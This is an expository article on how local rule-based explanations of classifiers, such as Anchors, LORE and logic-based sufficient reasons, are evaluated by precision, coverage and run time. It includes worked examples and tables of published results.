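# Evaluating local rule-based explanations of classifiers by precision, coverage and run time

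## Rules that explain a single prediction, and how they are found

A classifier is a model that assigns each input a class. In tabular data, an input is one row of a table, often describing one person, and each column is a feature. A standard test case is the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 rows of demographic information such as age, marital status and capital gains. A classifier learns from it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Accurate classifiers often combine hundreds of decision trees or thousands of numerical weights, so nobody can tell by reading the model why it put a particular person in a particular class. A local explanation accounts for the prediction f(x) that the classifier f gives for a single input x, without trying to describe how f behaves across all inputs.

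Such an explanation can be a rule, which is a set of conditions joined by "and", all of them true of x. Each condition is a test on one feature, such as "age between 28 and 37". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained 400 gradient-boosted trees on a class-balanced version of the Adult dataset, and for one prediction of low income they obtained the rule "no capital gain or loss, never married". The rule means that these facts are almost always sufficient for the classifier to predict an income of at most $50,000, whatever the person's age, job or schooling.

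### Why the scope of a rule is visible

Most earlier local explanations gave each feature a weight. LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, makes many altered copies of x, collects the classifier's predictions for them and fits a linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of weight-based methods, describes a design space with LIME's local linear model at one end and Anchors' local rule at the other. The two methods alter the input in closely related ways.

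A rule makes it clearer than a feature weight which other inputs the explanation applies to. A weight measures how strongly a feature pushed the prediction near x, but not how far from x the explanation holds. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier of film reviews. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" gets a positive weight, and a reader who assumes that "not" has the same effect in a review containing "not good" will be wrong. The rule for the same sentence requires both "not" and "bad", so the reader knows that it doesn't apply to a review that lacks either word.

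In a test of this, 26 students with some training in machine learning had to predict the classifier's output on new inputs and could answer "I don't know". On Adult, after one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89.2% of cases and were right in 68.3% of those. After one rule, they made a prediction in only 43.1% of cases but were right every time. After a second explanation, accuracy on Adult was similar (89.9% with LIME, 87.4% with rules). On a dataset about released prisoners, accuracy was tied after one explanation, but after two it was 95.8% with rules and 72.9% with LIME. The study is small and its results are uneven, but they fit the idea that people avoid unfounded guesses when they can see which inputs an explanation covers.

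A rule can show clearly which cases it covers and still cover too few to be useful. For a man whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, close to the point where the prediction flips, the method returned a rule with nine conditions, including his age band, occupation, race and country. Hardly anyone else satisfies it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the LIME weights may be more informative in such a case, though readers may still generalise them wrongly.

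### Precision, coverage and run time

The criteria for judging these rules go back to *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short forerunner of the Anchors paper. It named three properties that matter in an explanation. Coverage is how often readers think they can predict the model, precision is how accurate their predictions are, and effort is how much work predicting takes. Because the algorithm needed measures a computer could evaluate, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin estimated precision from samples and used the number of conditions as a proxy for effort. Their method looked for the shortest rule above a precision bound, while the 2018 version looks for the rule with the largest coverage.

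Later comparisons mostly score the rule and the method, without a human reader:

- Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained input.
- Coverage is the share of all inputs considered that satisfy the rule.
- Run time is the cost of finding one explanation, in seconds or in model queries, where a model query is one call to the classifier to get its prediction for one input.

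With z for a randomly drawn input and r for the rule, the first two are

precision(r) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r ]

coverage(r) = Pr[ z satisfies r ]

Precision and coverage both depend on where z comes from, and authors differ on its source. Run time measures computation, whereas the 2016 notion of effort concerns reading.

This example uses a classifier with three yes/no features, A, B and C, which is small enough to check by hand. It predicts 1 exactly when A and at least one of B and C hold. All eight inputs are equally likely. The input to explain is (1,1,1), for which the classifier predicts 1.

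| A | B | C | Prediction | Satisfies the rule "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Four of the eight inputs satisfy the rule whose only condition is "A", so its coverage is 4/8. Three of those four get the prediction 1, so its precision is 3/4. The rule is wrong about the fourth, (1,0,0), where only A holds. Some methods set a precision threshold τ, the lowest precision they accept in a rule. At the common setting of 0.95, such a method has to reject "A" or add conditions to it. A method without a threshold can return the rule unchanged.

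### How methods find a rule

Anchors needs only the ability to query the classifier and a perturbation distribution, the random process that produces altered versions of the explained input. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and draw the rest of the row from a validation set. The method tests candidate rules on these samples, adding one condition at a time, and keeps the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches τ. Because precision is estimated from samples, the true precision is required to reach τ only with probability at least 1 − δ, where the failure probability δ was 0.05 in their experiments. The search therefore maximises coverage subject to a constraint on precision. It does not optimise or constrain run time, although the sampling scheme is designed to save queries. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing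 old rules but keeps the same objective. Anchors is weakest on numeric features, which the user has to cut into intervals beforehand (discretisation). *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) objects that there is no established way to choose the cuts and that the search cannot move them afterwards.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which also works from queries alone. A genetic algorithm starts from copies of x, then mutates and recombines them over ten generations to produce two groups of close neighbours, one that gets the same prediction as x and one that gets a different prediction. LORE fits a decision tree to both groups and reads the rule off the path that x follows from root to leaf, for example "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900" for a refused loan.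 Fitting the tree sets the cut points, so no prior discretisation is necessary. Other leaves supply counterfactual rules, which show what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. The tree is fitted for fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier on the neighbours. LORE has no precision threshold, which Guidotti and colleagues count as an advantage because the user has nothing to set. They measure precision and coverage only afterwards, and they considered run time when they chose 1,000 neighbours as a reasonable compromise. The quality of the rule depends on the tree. In their comparison of ways to generate neighbours, LORE's tree gave the explained input the same class as the classifier about 96% of the time, and in the remaining cases the rule came from a leaf of the wrong class. *ReasonX* (2026), a more recent related method, takes its rules from a surrogate tree fixed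 in advance.

**Fitting a box around the input.** A box is a rule that assigns each numeric feature an interval and each categorical feature a set of allowed values. *MAIRE* (Sharma, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) keeps the objective of Anchors, the largest coverage above a minimum precision, but lets the method choose the ends of the intervals. Counting the rows inside a box gives a step function with no usable slope, so *MAIRE* substitutes a smooth approximation and moves the sides of the box by gradient steps. One of its rules for Adult covers high-school graduates older than 17 and no older than 43 with a capital loss of at most 1,291.44, at a coverage of 0.35 and a precision of 0.95. MaxBox and PRIM, two older data-mining methods, start with a box around all the data and shrink it. MaxBox picks a row of the wrong class inside the box, branches into smaller boxes that exclude it, and abandons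 every branch that cannot beat the best box found so far with no wrong-class rows. PRIM removes thin slices from the sides and then adds some back. Neither method originally required the box to contain a particular input. Dandl and colleagues added that requirement and gave all three methods the task of finding the largest box with a precision of exactly 1. These versions need a dataset and one query per row. The precision of 1 holds only for those rows, and the classifier may well behave differently between them.

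**Logical computation.** A solver can close those gaps if it has access to the classifier's internals. These methods translate the whole model into logical or linear constraints and compute a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. A different, shorter set may still exist. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or PI-explanations. The usual procedure starts with all the feature values of x and tries to release them one by one. Each time, the solver looks for an input that agrees with x on the remaining values but gets another class. If there is none, the released feature stays free. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning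 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features, though a single check can be hard. They regard anchors as heuristic approximations of these explanations. Sufficient reasons must have a precision of exactly 1, but the definition does not include coverage, which is low because the classic conditions have the form "height = 180 cm", which almost nobody else satisfies. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, widen each value into an interval as far as the guarantee allows, which increases coverage but takes more time.

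Proponents of logic-based explanation sharply criticize query-based methods. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces the logic-based approach to two research teams that independently set out to replace informal explanations. Marques-Silva objects that an explanation without a guarantee can fit opposite predictions, so that the same stated reason applies to an approved loan and a declined one. The objection is logically correct, and a precision of 0.95 already implies that a rule has such exceptions. How much the objection matters depends on whether these exceptions occur in practice, because a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has.

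A method can read a classifier's internals without guaranteeing that its explanations are correct. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) read candidate rules directly from the branches of a tree ensemble and select among them by the user's preferences. They class the result as heuristic. In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) borrow the idea of a minimal sufficient set and the solver from the logical school, but they test sufficiency by querying the classifier on randomly altered inputs and require a threshold τ instead of certainty. Their objective is to find the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which is essentially the same as that of the 2016 forerunner of Anchors.

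Some baselines in these comparisons were designed to learn rules for a whole dataset rather than to explain a single prediction. According to *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024), SkopeRules fits a random forest to the class labels, collects rules from its trees and keeps those that pass thresholds for both precision and recall (the share of the target class that a rule captures). CORELS, the subject of *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), searches for a single ordered list of rules. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that CORELS minimises the training error plus a penalty on the list's length, and uses branch and bound to prove that no better list exists. CORELS sets no precision threshold for individual rules, and it takes coverage into account only by skipping rules that capture too few rows to justify their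 penalty.

Both learners need only labelled rows, not access to a classifier. An experimenter can turn them into explainers by replacing the true labels with the classifier's predictions, which takes one query per row, and then picking a rule that x satisfies. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* uses SkopeRules as a baseline alongside Anchors, with cluster labels in place of classes. However, SkopeRules may have no rule for a given x, whereas Anchors can always fall back on fixing every feature, which satisfies any precision threshold. A rule in the middle of a CORELS list applies only to inputs that satisfy none of the rules above it, so its own conditions don't show its full scope.

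## Precision: how reliably a rule fixes the prediction

Anchors discards any rule whose precision falls below the threshold τ, so a great deal depends on how one measures precision. Ribeiro and colleagues write a rule as A. With the letter r instead, which keeps the rule apart from the feature A of the worked example, their formula is

prec(r) = E_{z ~ D(z|r)} [ 1[ f(z) = f(x) ] ]

D is the perturbation distribution or, more generally, whatever process supplies the test inputs, and D(z|r) is the same process limited to inputs that satisfy r. 1[ f(z) = f(x) ] equals 1 if z gets the same prediction as x and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average. This is the precision defined earlier, with the source of z made explicit. Ribeiro and colleagues included D in their definition in 2016, and *MAnchors* uses essentially the same formula in 2025.

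### One rule, several precisions

A rule's precision depends on the choice of D. Some experimenters take z from the rows of a dataset, preferably rows that were not used to train the classifier. These inputs are realistic, but a narrow rule may match only a dozen of them, which gives a rough estimate of precision. If only x itself satisfies the rule, the precision is 1 whatever the classifier predicts.

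Other experimenters generate perturbed inputs, as Anchors and LORE do. They can generate as many test inputs as their computing time allows, though some may not describe a real person. Logic-based methods consider the whole input space, meaning every combination of values that the features can take. A solver uses no distribution, since a single exception shows that the rule does not guarantee the prediction. But calculating a percentage over the whole space requires weighting the combinations, and the usual choice is to treat them all as equally likely.

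The three-feature classifier from the worked example shows how much a rule's precision can vary with the population. Over all eight inputs, the rule "A" scores 0.75, because it fails when B and C are both absent. Now suppose that B means "has a landline", C means "has a mobile phone", and the population consists of people who answered a telephone survey. B and C are then never both absent, so six inputs remain. If these are equally likely, the same rule scores 1.0 for the same classifier, because the one input on which it fails doesn't occur.

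A sampler that draws B and C independently gives a third answer. B and C each hold for two thirds of the population, so both are absent in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the samples.

| Where z comes from | Share with neither B nor C, given A | Precision of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs, equally likely | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| B and C drawn separately at their population rates | 1/9 | 0.89 |
| The population itself | 0 | 1.00 |

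At τ = 0.95 the rule passes on the population and fails on the other two.

### How Anchors samples a table

Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the features that a rule leaves free by sampling the rest of a validation row as a whole. Taken literally, this means picking a real row, overwriting the features that the rule mentions, and leaving the rest unchanged. This works well for the rule "A" because B and C come from the same person, so they are never both absent. The estimate is 1.0, which is correct for the population.

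Sampling the rest of the row as a whole does not always give the right precision. The input (1,0,1) also gets the prediction 1, and one possible rule for it is "A and not B". In the population everybody without B has C, so this rule has a precision of 1.0 among real rows. The sampler picks any row, sets A to 1 and B to 0, and keeps the row's value of C. Since C holds in only two thirds of the rows, the other third of the samples have neither B nor C, which never happens in the population, and the estimate is 0.67. The sampler keeps the links among the free features but breaks the links between those features and the ones in the rule. On Adult, it can put "husband" in a woman's row. The estimate may be too low or too high, depending on how the classifier treats such rows.

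The same difficulty is more obvious with non-tabular data. To explain a classifier's prediction for an image, Ribeiro and colleagues hold some segments fixed and cover the rest with another image. They concede that the perturbation distribution D is "quite unrealistic" in this case.

### Quantities that resemble precision

Several other quantities share part of the formula, and authors don't always keep the names apart.

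| Quantity | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | z gets the same prediction as x | inputs that satisfy the rule |
| Accuracy | the classifier predicts the true label of z | all inputs |
| Fidelity | a surrogate model agrees with the classifier on z | all inputs in the neighbourhood |
| Joint share | z satisfies the rule and gets the same prediction as x | all inputs |

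A rule can have high precision even when the classifier is often wrong, because precision doesn't measure whether the prediction is true. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues explained a classifier that predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend. The classifier's accuracy was 0.63, yet Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99 for its rules.

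LORE builds its tree for high fidelity, but a tree with high fidelity can still give a rule with low precision. Suppose the tree disagrees with the classifier on 30 of 1,000 neighbours, and all 30 are among the 100 neighbours in the same leaf as x. The tree's fidelity is 97%, but the rule for that leaf has a precision of only 70%.

The joint share equals precision times coverage. For the rule "A" over all eight inputs it is 3/8, against a precision of 3/4.

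*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term precision for the joint share. Its method explains a random forest's prediction for x by selecting some of the trees that voted for the prediction and merging the conditions along x's path through each of them. The paper defines precision as the number of instances in the dataset that satisfy both the conditions and the prediction, divided by the total number of instances in the dataset.

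The precision values that Allana and colleagues report cannot be joint shares. A joint share can never exceed coverage, because every input it counts also satisfies the rule. For forests trained without privacy protection, they report precision between 39% and 82%, but coverage on three of their four datasets is only 1% to 15%. On the fourth, a dataset of credit-card defaults, coverage is 20% to 45%, still below the precision of 66% or more that they report for forests of ten trees. Most likely they divided by the number of inputs that satisfy the rule. That would give either ordinary precision or what they call confidence, which has the same denominator but counts correctly classified samples. The printed formula is also identical to their formula for a tree's accuracy, so it may be a slip. A reader who trusted it and divided the reported values by coverage to recover ordinary precision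 would get figures well over 100%.

If 39% to 82% is ordinary precision, it is low compared with the usual threshold of 0.95, even though the conditions come directly from the forest's trees. The merging step may partly explain this. When several trees test the same feature, the method keeps the loosest cut, for example "at most 250" where another tree has "at most 10". An input with the value 200 satisfies the merged rule but leaves x's path in the stricter tree, so that tree's vote may change.

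### A guarantee for each rule, or a high average

Because Anchors estimates precision from samples, its requirement on each rule is

P( prec(r) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the sampling, since the precision of a rule is fixed once the classifier and D are given. An unlucky batch of samples can make a rule with precision below τ appear to reach it, and the failure probability δ limits how often this happens. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of the rule it is testing. If τ lies between them, it keeps sampling until either the lower bound rises above τ and the rule passes, or the upper bound drops below τ and the rule fails. The number of samples this takes affects the run time.

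A high mean precision is a weaker claim than a guarantee for each rule, and a table of means does not show how many rules fall below the threshold. Suppose a method explains 100 predictions, with 90 rules that have a precision of 1.0 and ten that have a precision of 0.6. The mean is 0.96, above a threshold of 0.95, but ten people have received a rule that fails four times in ten. With a guarantee for each rule and δ = 0.05, one would expect no more than about five rules in a hundred to fall below the threshold, and most of those only slightly, since a very poor rule seldom produces a batch of samples good enough to pass.

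*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) uses δ for the precision threshold itself, so a high δ is desirable in that paper but undesirable in the Anchors paper.

Both the guarantee and the average hold only for the D from which the samples were drawn. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but cannot correct a D that misrepresents the population.

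### Is an anchor sufficient?

The rules that Anchors returns are known as anchors, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe them as "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. They explain that once the anchor holds, changes to the other features "do not matter". Researchers who compute explanations with logical solvers object that this is usually false. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, puts the objection most sharply. If the other features really don't matter, then every input that satisfies the anchor must get the same prediction as x:

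for all z: if z satisfies r, then f(z) = f(x)

A solver can test this by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies r and gets a different prediction.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this test on Adult, two credit datasets (Lending and German) and two reoffending datasets (Recidivism and Compas). For each dataset, they trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3, then used Anchors to explain the prediction for every distinct row. The solver sorted the anchors into three groups.

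| Dataset | Rows explained | Counterexample exists | No counterexample, but a condition is redundant | No counterexample, nothing redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the datasets, most anchors are not sufficient in the logical sense. Lending is a clear exception, which shows that the result depends heavily on the data and the classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired the faulty anchors by adding conditions until no counterexample remained, then dropping any that were no longer needed. After repair or trimming, the average length rose from 2.8 conditions to 4.2 on Adult and from 2.2 to 9.0 on German, but only from 1.3 to 1.4 on Lending.

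One of their examples, small enough to check by hand, uses the Zoo dataset, which sorts animals into seven classes. The model is deliberately simple, with one tree per class, each testing a single feature. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor for this prediction has four conditions: the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no fins, and meets a condition about teeth. A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

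Hair and teeth do not affect the model's prediction. With milk and fins fixed, five yes/no features still matter: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. The model predicts "reptile" for only 3 of their 32 combinations, so the anchor's precision is about 0.09 if all combinations are equally likely. Of the other 29 combinations, 28 have feathers, six legs or no backbone, and the last is the toad's. The repaired rule requires no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

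The toad is a real row in the data, so this counterexample is not an impossible animal. But in general, the solver's verdict doesn't distinguish an anchor that fails on one input in a million from one that fails on half of them. An anchor with two conditions on the German data leaves about 19 features free, and it would be surprising if none of the enormous number of combinations changed the prediction. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how far the precision of these anchors falls short of 1.

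### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska and colleagues measured the size of the shortfall. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, because one can translate such a network exactly into a logical formula. They combined this formula with two others, one for the anchor and one for the set of permitted inputs. A model counter, which is a program that counts the solutions of a formula, then supplied the precision as a ratio:

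precision = (solutions with the same prediction as x) / (all solutions)

They computed anchors for 300 randomly chosen test inputs from each of three datasets, with τ = 0.95. The mean reported precision was above 0.99 on all three. When they allowed every combination of feature values, the precision found by counting differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.34 for Adult, 0.25 for Recidivism and 0.13 for Lending. The typical anchor on Adult therefore had a precision of around 0.65 over the whole input space. This is much more serious than the existence of a counterexample, because 0.65 is far below the 0.95 threshold.

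They then allowed only inputs close to x, meaning those that satisfy the anchor and differ from x in at most half of the remaining features. The mean gap fell to 0.20 for Adult and 0.08 for Lending, and barely changed for Recidivism (0.21). Since the anchors and the networks were the same in both runs, the improvement can only come from the change in distribution.

The counts are approximate. At the settings Narodytska and colleagues used, the counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with a probability of 80%. They relied on earlier experience and their own preliminary runs, which both put the actual error nearer 4%. An error of about 4% could not produce the gap on Adult. Counting has since improved. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that handles binarized networks directly, without first translating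 them into ordinary logical clauses, and comes with a separate program to check its certificates.

These gaps arise mainly because Anchors draws its samples from a validation set while the model counter weights all combinations equally, not because counting is more exact than sampling. Narodytska and colleagues point out that plain random sampling could have measured the precision very efficiently when all inputs are permitted. They chose a model counter because it can also handle restrictions on the inputs. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) takes a formal approach but accepts explanations that reach a precision threshold below 1. In its preliminary experiments, counting and sampling gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97.

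### Ruling out impossible inputs

If the choice of distribution is the main problem, many of the solver's counterexamples may be inputs that could never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They removed the class column from each dataset and searched for short rules that predict each remaining feature from the others and hold in every training row. One rule for Adult is "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". A counterexample to an anchor now had to obey all these rules, so an unmarried husband no longer counted.

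They used three kinds of classifier and 24 public datasets, which became 62 after they split the numeric features into four, five or six intervals. The simplest kind of classifier, a decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules.

| Classifier | Correct anchors, all inputs permitted | Correct anchors, mined rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.03% | 73.85% |
| Boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% |
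| Binarized neural networks | 6.57% | 70.1% |

Between half and two thirds of all anchors failed only on inputs that the mined rules exclude. More than a quarter failed on inputs that break none of the rules.

The second column is reliable only if the mined rules are true. Yu and colleagues extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on average a rule held for about 99% of the rows they had kept back for testing. At that rate, a new row breaks about 20 rules on average. These failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but if they are spread more evenly, the rules together exclude many real people, and the 70% figures are too favorable to Anchors. The figures can also err against Anchors, because the training data can't reveal every impossible combination, and some of the remaining counterexamples may be as impossible as the unmarried husband.

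A more recent test shows how hard it is to do this fairly. Bassan and colleagues used event logs from banks and IT support, where a recurrent neural network predicts the next step in a process such as a loan application. They ran Anchors on the first 200 test cases of each of four logs, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. They checked the anchors by sampling rather than with a solver. They held the features in the anchor fixed, drew the others from a uniform distribution and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Of the anchors found in time, 16.52% passed on the Helpdesk log, 16.22% on BPI12wc, 8.78% on BPI17o and 52.17% on BPI13in. The last figure rests on few anchors, because Anchors met the time limit for only 4.26% of predictions on that log. Bassan and colleagues describe the proportion as under 20% on all four logs, which is true only if every prediction without an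 anchor counts as a failure.

Uniform values make the test especially harsh here, because a log in which activities and times vary independently hardly resembles a real process, and an anchor that leaves an event's position free allows events in an impossible order. Bassan and colleagues recognise the ordering problem and keep all positions fixed in their method, a network that outputs a set of sufficient features along with each prediction. Fixing the positions gives their method an advantage over Anchors in the comparison, and its training also rewards predictions that stay the same when the other features change. Even so, only 41% to 81% of its explanations passed, depending on the log and the settings.

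### What the test results mean for Anchors

Anchors can be defended by its original definition, which allows exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues put "sufficient" in quotation marks in their abstract, wrote that the prediction is "(almost) always the same" when the anchor holds, and defined an anchor by its average agreement under D. Suppose that in the telephone example 2% of the people with A have neither kind of phone. The rule "A" then has a precision of 0.98, so Anchors may return it, but a solver will refute it at once. These results don't conflict, because the solver tests for a precision of exactly 1 over every possible input, and Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed that Anchors guarantees this.

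Marques-Silva concedes part of this defence. He notes that the 2019 percentages assume all inputs are possible, and that the results are less negative with background knowledge. He still concludes that such explanations are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, and advises against using them wherever trust matters.

The objection is right about the wording, because "do not matter" is a stronger claim than the definition supports. A loan applicant who reads that two facts were sufficient for a refusal will not know to add "with a probability of at least 0.95, for rows resembling our validation set". The defence also doesn't address the counting study's finding that a reported precision of 0.99 can drop to about 0.65 when the distribution changes. Precision will probably drop by an unknown amount when someone applies an anchor to a different population or to inputs chosen to get round the rule.

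These four studies, however, provide little evidence about whether anchors reach the precision claimed for them, because that precision is defined under Anchors' own D and none of the studies measured it. Ignatiev and colleagues and Yu and colleagues looked for single exceptions, while Narodytska and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues weighted the inputs uniformly. A direct test would draw a fresh sample from D for each anchor and count how many anchors have precision below τ. Scoring the same anchors on new real rows would then show how much the pasted rows distort the estimate, which is probably what most users want to know. A user who cannot tolerate any exception needs a solver and, on data like German, will have to accept rules about four times as long.

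## Coverage: how many inputs a rule applies to

Like precision, the coverage of a rule depends on the distribution D. With r(z) equal to 1 if the input z satisfies the rule r and 0 otherwise, the definition that Ribeiro and colleagues give is

cov(r) = E_{z ~ D} [ r(z) ]

Coverage is an average over all of D, whereas precision is an average over only the inputs that satisfy the rule. The formula does not include the classifier f, so measuring coverage takes no model queries. In the three-feature example, the rule "A and B" covers two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. In the telephone survey, where only six inputs occur, it covers two of six, or 33%.

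### Rows, nearby points and volumes

The most natural D is a table of real rows, and Anchors comes close to this on tabular data. Its sampler overwrites only the features that a rule mentions. Anchors computes coverage from samples drawn without a rule, so every sample is an intact validation row. The impossible combinations that can distort precision therefore don't affect coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured coverage in their published results by counting the rows of a separate test set that satisfied each rule. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% for a neural network on data about released prisoners to 28.6% for logistic regression on loan data. On Adult it was between 7.6% and 10.7%, depending on the classifier, so a reader can use a typical rule to predict the classifier's output for about one person in ten. They also report the share of test rows that satisfy at least one rule in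 a set. For boosted trees on the prisoner data, a single rule covered 4.8% of rows on average, while a set of ten rules, chosen to cover as many validation rows as possible, covered about 50%.

Real rows are of little use for measuring the coverage of very narrow rules. Rocha Filho and colleagues, who widen the conditions of sufficient reasons into intervals, tested their methods on 12 numeric datasets. They define coverage as a proportion but give row counts in their tables. On a blood-donation dataset with 748 rows and four features, a rule for a linear classifier covers about 520 rows. On Wine, with 178 rows and 13 features, it covers an average of 1.2 rows, and on the datasets with 18, 30 and 34 features the average is between 1.01 and 1.07. Every input satisfies its own rule, so the lowest possible count is 1, and most of these rules cover no other row in the data.

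When a solver widens one interval as far as it can, it may use up the room that the other intervals need. The better of the two methods compared therefore widens each interval only part of the way at first and finishes in a second pass. On the Glass dataset, it raised average coverage from 1.46 rows to 2.52 out of 214. This is its largest average gain, at 72.60%, but percentage gains are misleading when the counts are this low.

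To tell narrow rules apart, Rocha Filho and colleagues also generated 100 artificial inputs around each explained input. They scaled the features to run from 0 to 1 and changed each by at most 0.1. On the two datasets with the most features, they lowered the limit to 0.001 because otherwise both methods might have covered none of the points. This kind of coverage measures how much of a small neighbourhood of x a rule covers. The experimenter chooses the size of that neighbourhood, so a rule that covers 90% of the points within 0.001 may be much narrower than one that covers 10% within 0.1.

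One can also calculate the coverage of a box without a sample. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, divide the length of each interval by the full range of its feature and multiply the results. If age runs from 20 to 80 and weight from 50 to 150 kg, the rule "age 60 to 80, weight 80 to 150" has a coverage of 20/60 × 70/100, or about 23%. This is the rule's share of the volume of the input space, and it equals the share of people covered only if all combinations of age and weight are equally common.

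Izza and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the length of an interval with the share of training rows inside it. This accounts for some values being more common than others, but multiplying the shares still treats the features as independent. Suppose 40% of the people in a dataset are husbands and 46% are married. The rule "husband and married" covers 40% of the dataset, because every husband is married, but the product is 18%.

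### Coverage as a share of feature subsets

Xing and Lagniez use a formula in which no other inputs appear. They draw random subsets X₁, …, X_N of the features of x and count how many contain all the features in the rule. With C for the set of features in the rule,

cov(C) = (number of subsets X_j that contain C) / N

Suppose that each feature enters a subset with probability p, independently of the others. A rule with k features is then inside a random subset with probability p^k. At p = 1/2, this is 2 to the power of −k:

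| Features in the rule | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

Xing and Lagniez list 0.5 as the probability in their experiments on point clouds, which are three-dimensional shapes made of points. Most of their coverages on tabular data are close to 50%, which is consistent with the same probability and rules that have a single condition.

The formula depends only on the length of the rule. A single condition scores 50% whether it holds for 90% of people or for one in a thousand. The score therefore measures how short a rule is, which is useful to know but easier to read as a number of conditions. On Wine, the rules of Xing and Lagniez have a coverage of about 50%, while the widened rules of Rocha Filho and colleagues cover under 1% of the rows. The classifiers and rules also differ, but the choice of formula alone could account for a gap this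 large.

The formula suits its original setting, point clouds, because a region of one cloud doesn't recur in another, so it makes little sense to count the other objects that satisfy the rule. It is also a special case of Ribeiro and colleagues' definition. When they explain a text or an image, D keeps some parts of x and replaces the rest, and r(z) = 1 means that the sample z keeps every part named in the rule. In a table, however, other rows can satisfy the same condition, so an experimenter can still use the ordinary count.

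When conditions are intervals, rules of similar length can differ widely in coverage. On bupa, a dataset of liver tests, Izza and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for random forests. Both had just under five conditions on average, but one covered 0.39% of the volume and the other 4.20%. A longer rule can even cover more than a shorter one. For example, "over 20 and earning more than $5,000" applies to more people than "over 80". According to the documentation of PyXAI, an explanation library from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, an explanation chosen for its generality can have far more conditions than a sufficient reason.

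### The ceiling set by class frequency

The joint share, which equals precision times coverage, cannot exceed q, the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to the class of x:

cov(r) × prec(r) = Pr[ z satisfies r and f(z) = f(x) ] ≤ Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ] = q

Dividing by the precision gives a ceiling for coverage:

cov(r) ≤ q / prec(r)

Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for 24% of rows and a low income for the other 76%. A rule that explains a high-income prediction with a precision of 0.95 can cover at most 0.24/0.95 of rows, about 25%. For a low-income prediction, the maximum at the same precision is 80%. A coverage of 20% is therefore close to the maximum for a high-income prediction but only a quarter of the maximum for a low-income one.

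The ceiling also limits the average coverage over a dataset. If an experimenter picks the inputs to explain at random, a class with share q makes up a fraction q of them, and the rule for each of these inputs has a coverage of at most q/prec. The highest possible average is therefore the sum of q² over all classes, divided by the precision.

| Classes, by share of predictions | Highest possible average coverage at a precision of 0.95 |
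|---|---|
| Two classes, 24% and 76% | 67% |
| Two classes, 50% each | 53% |
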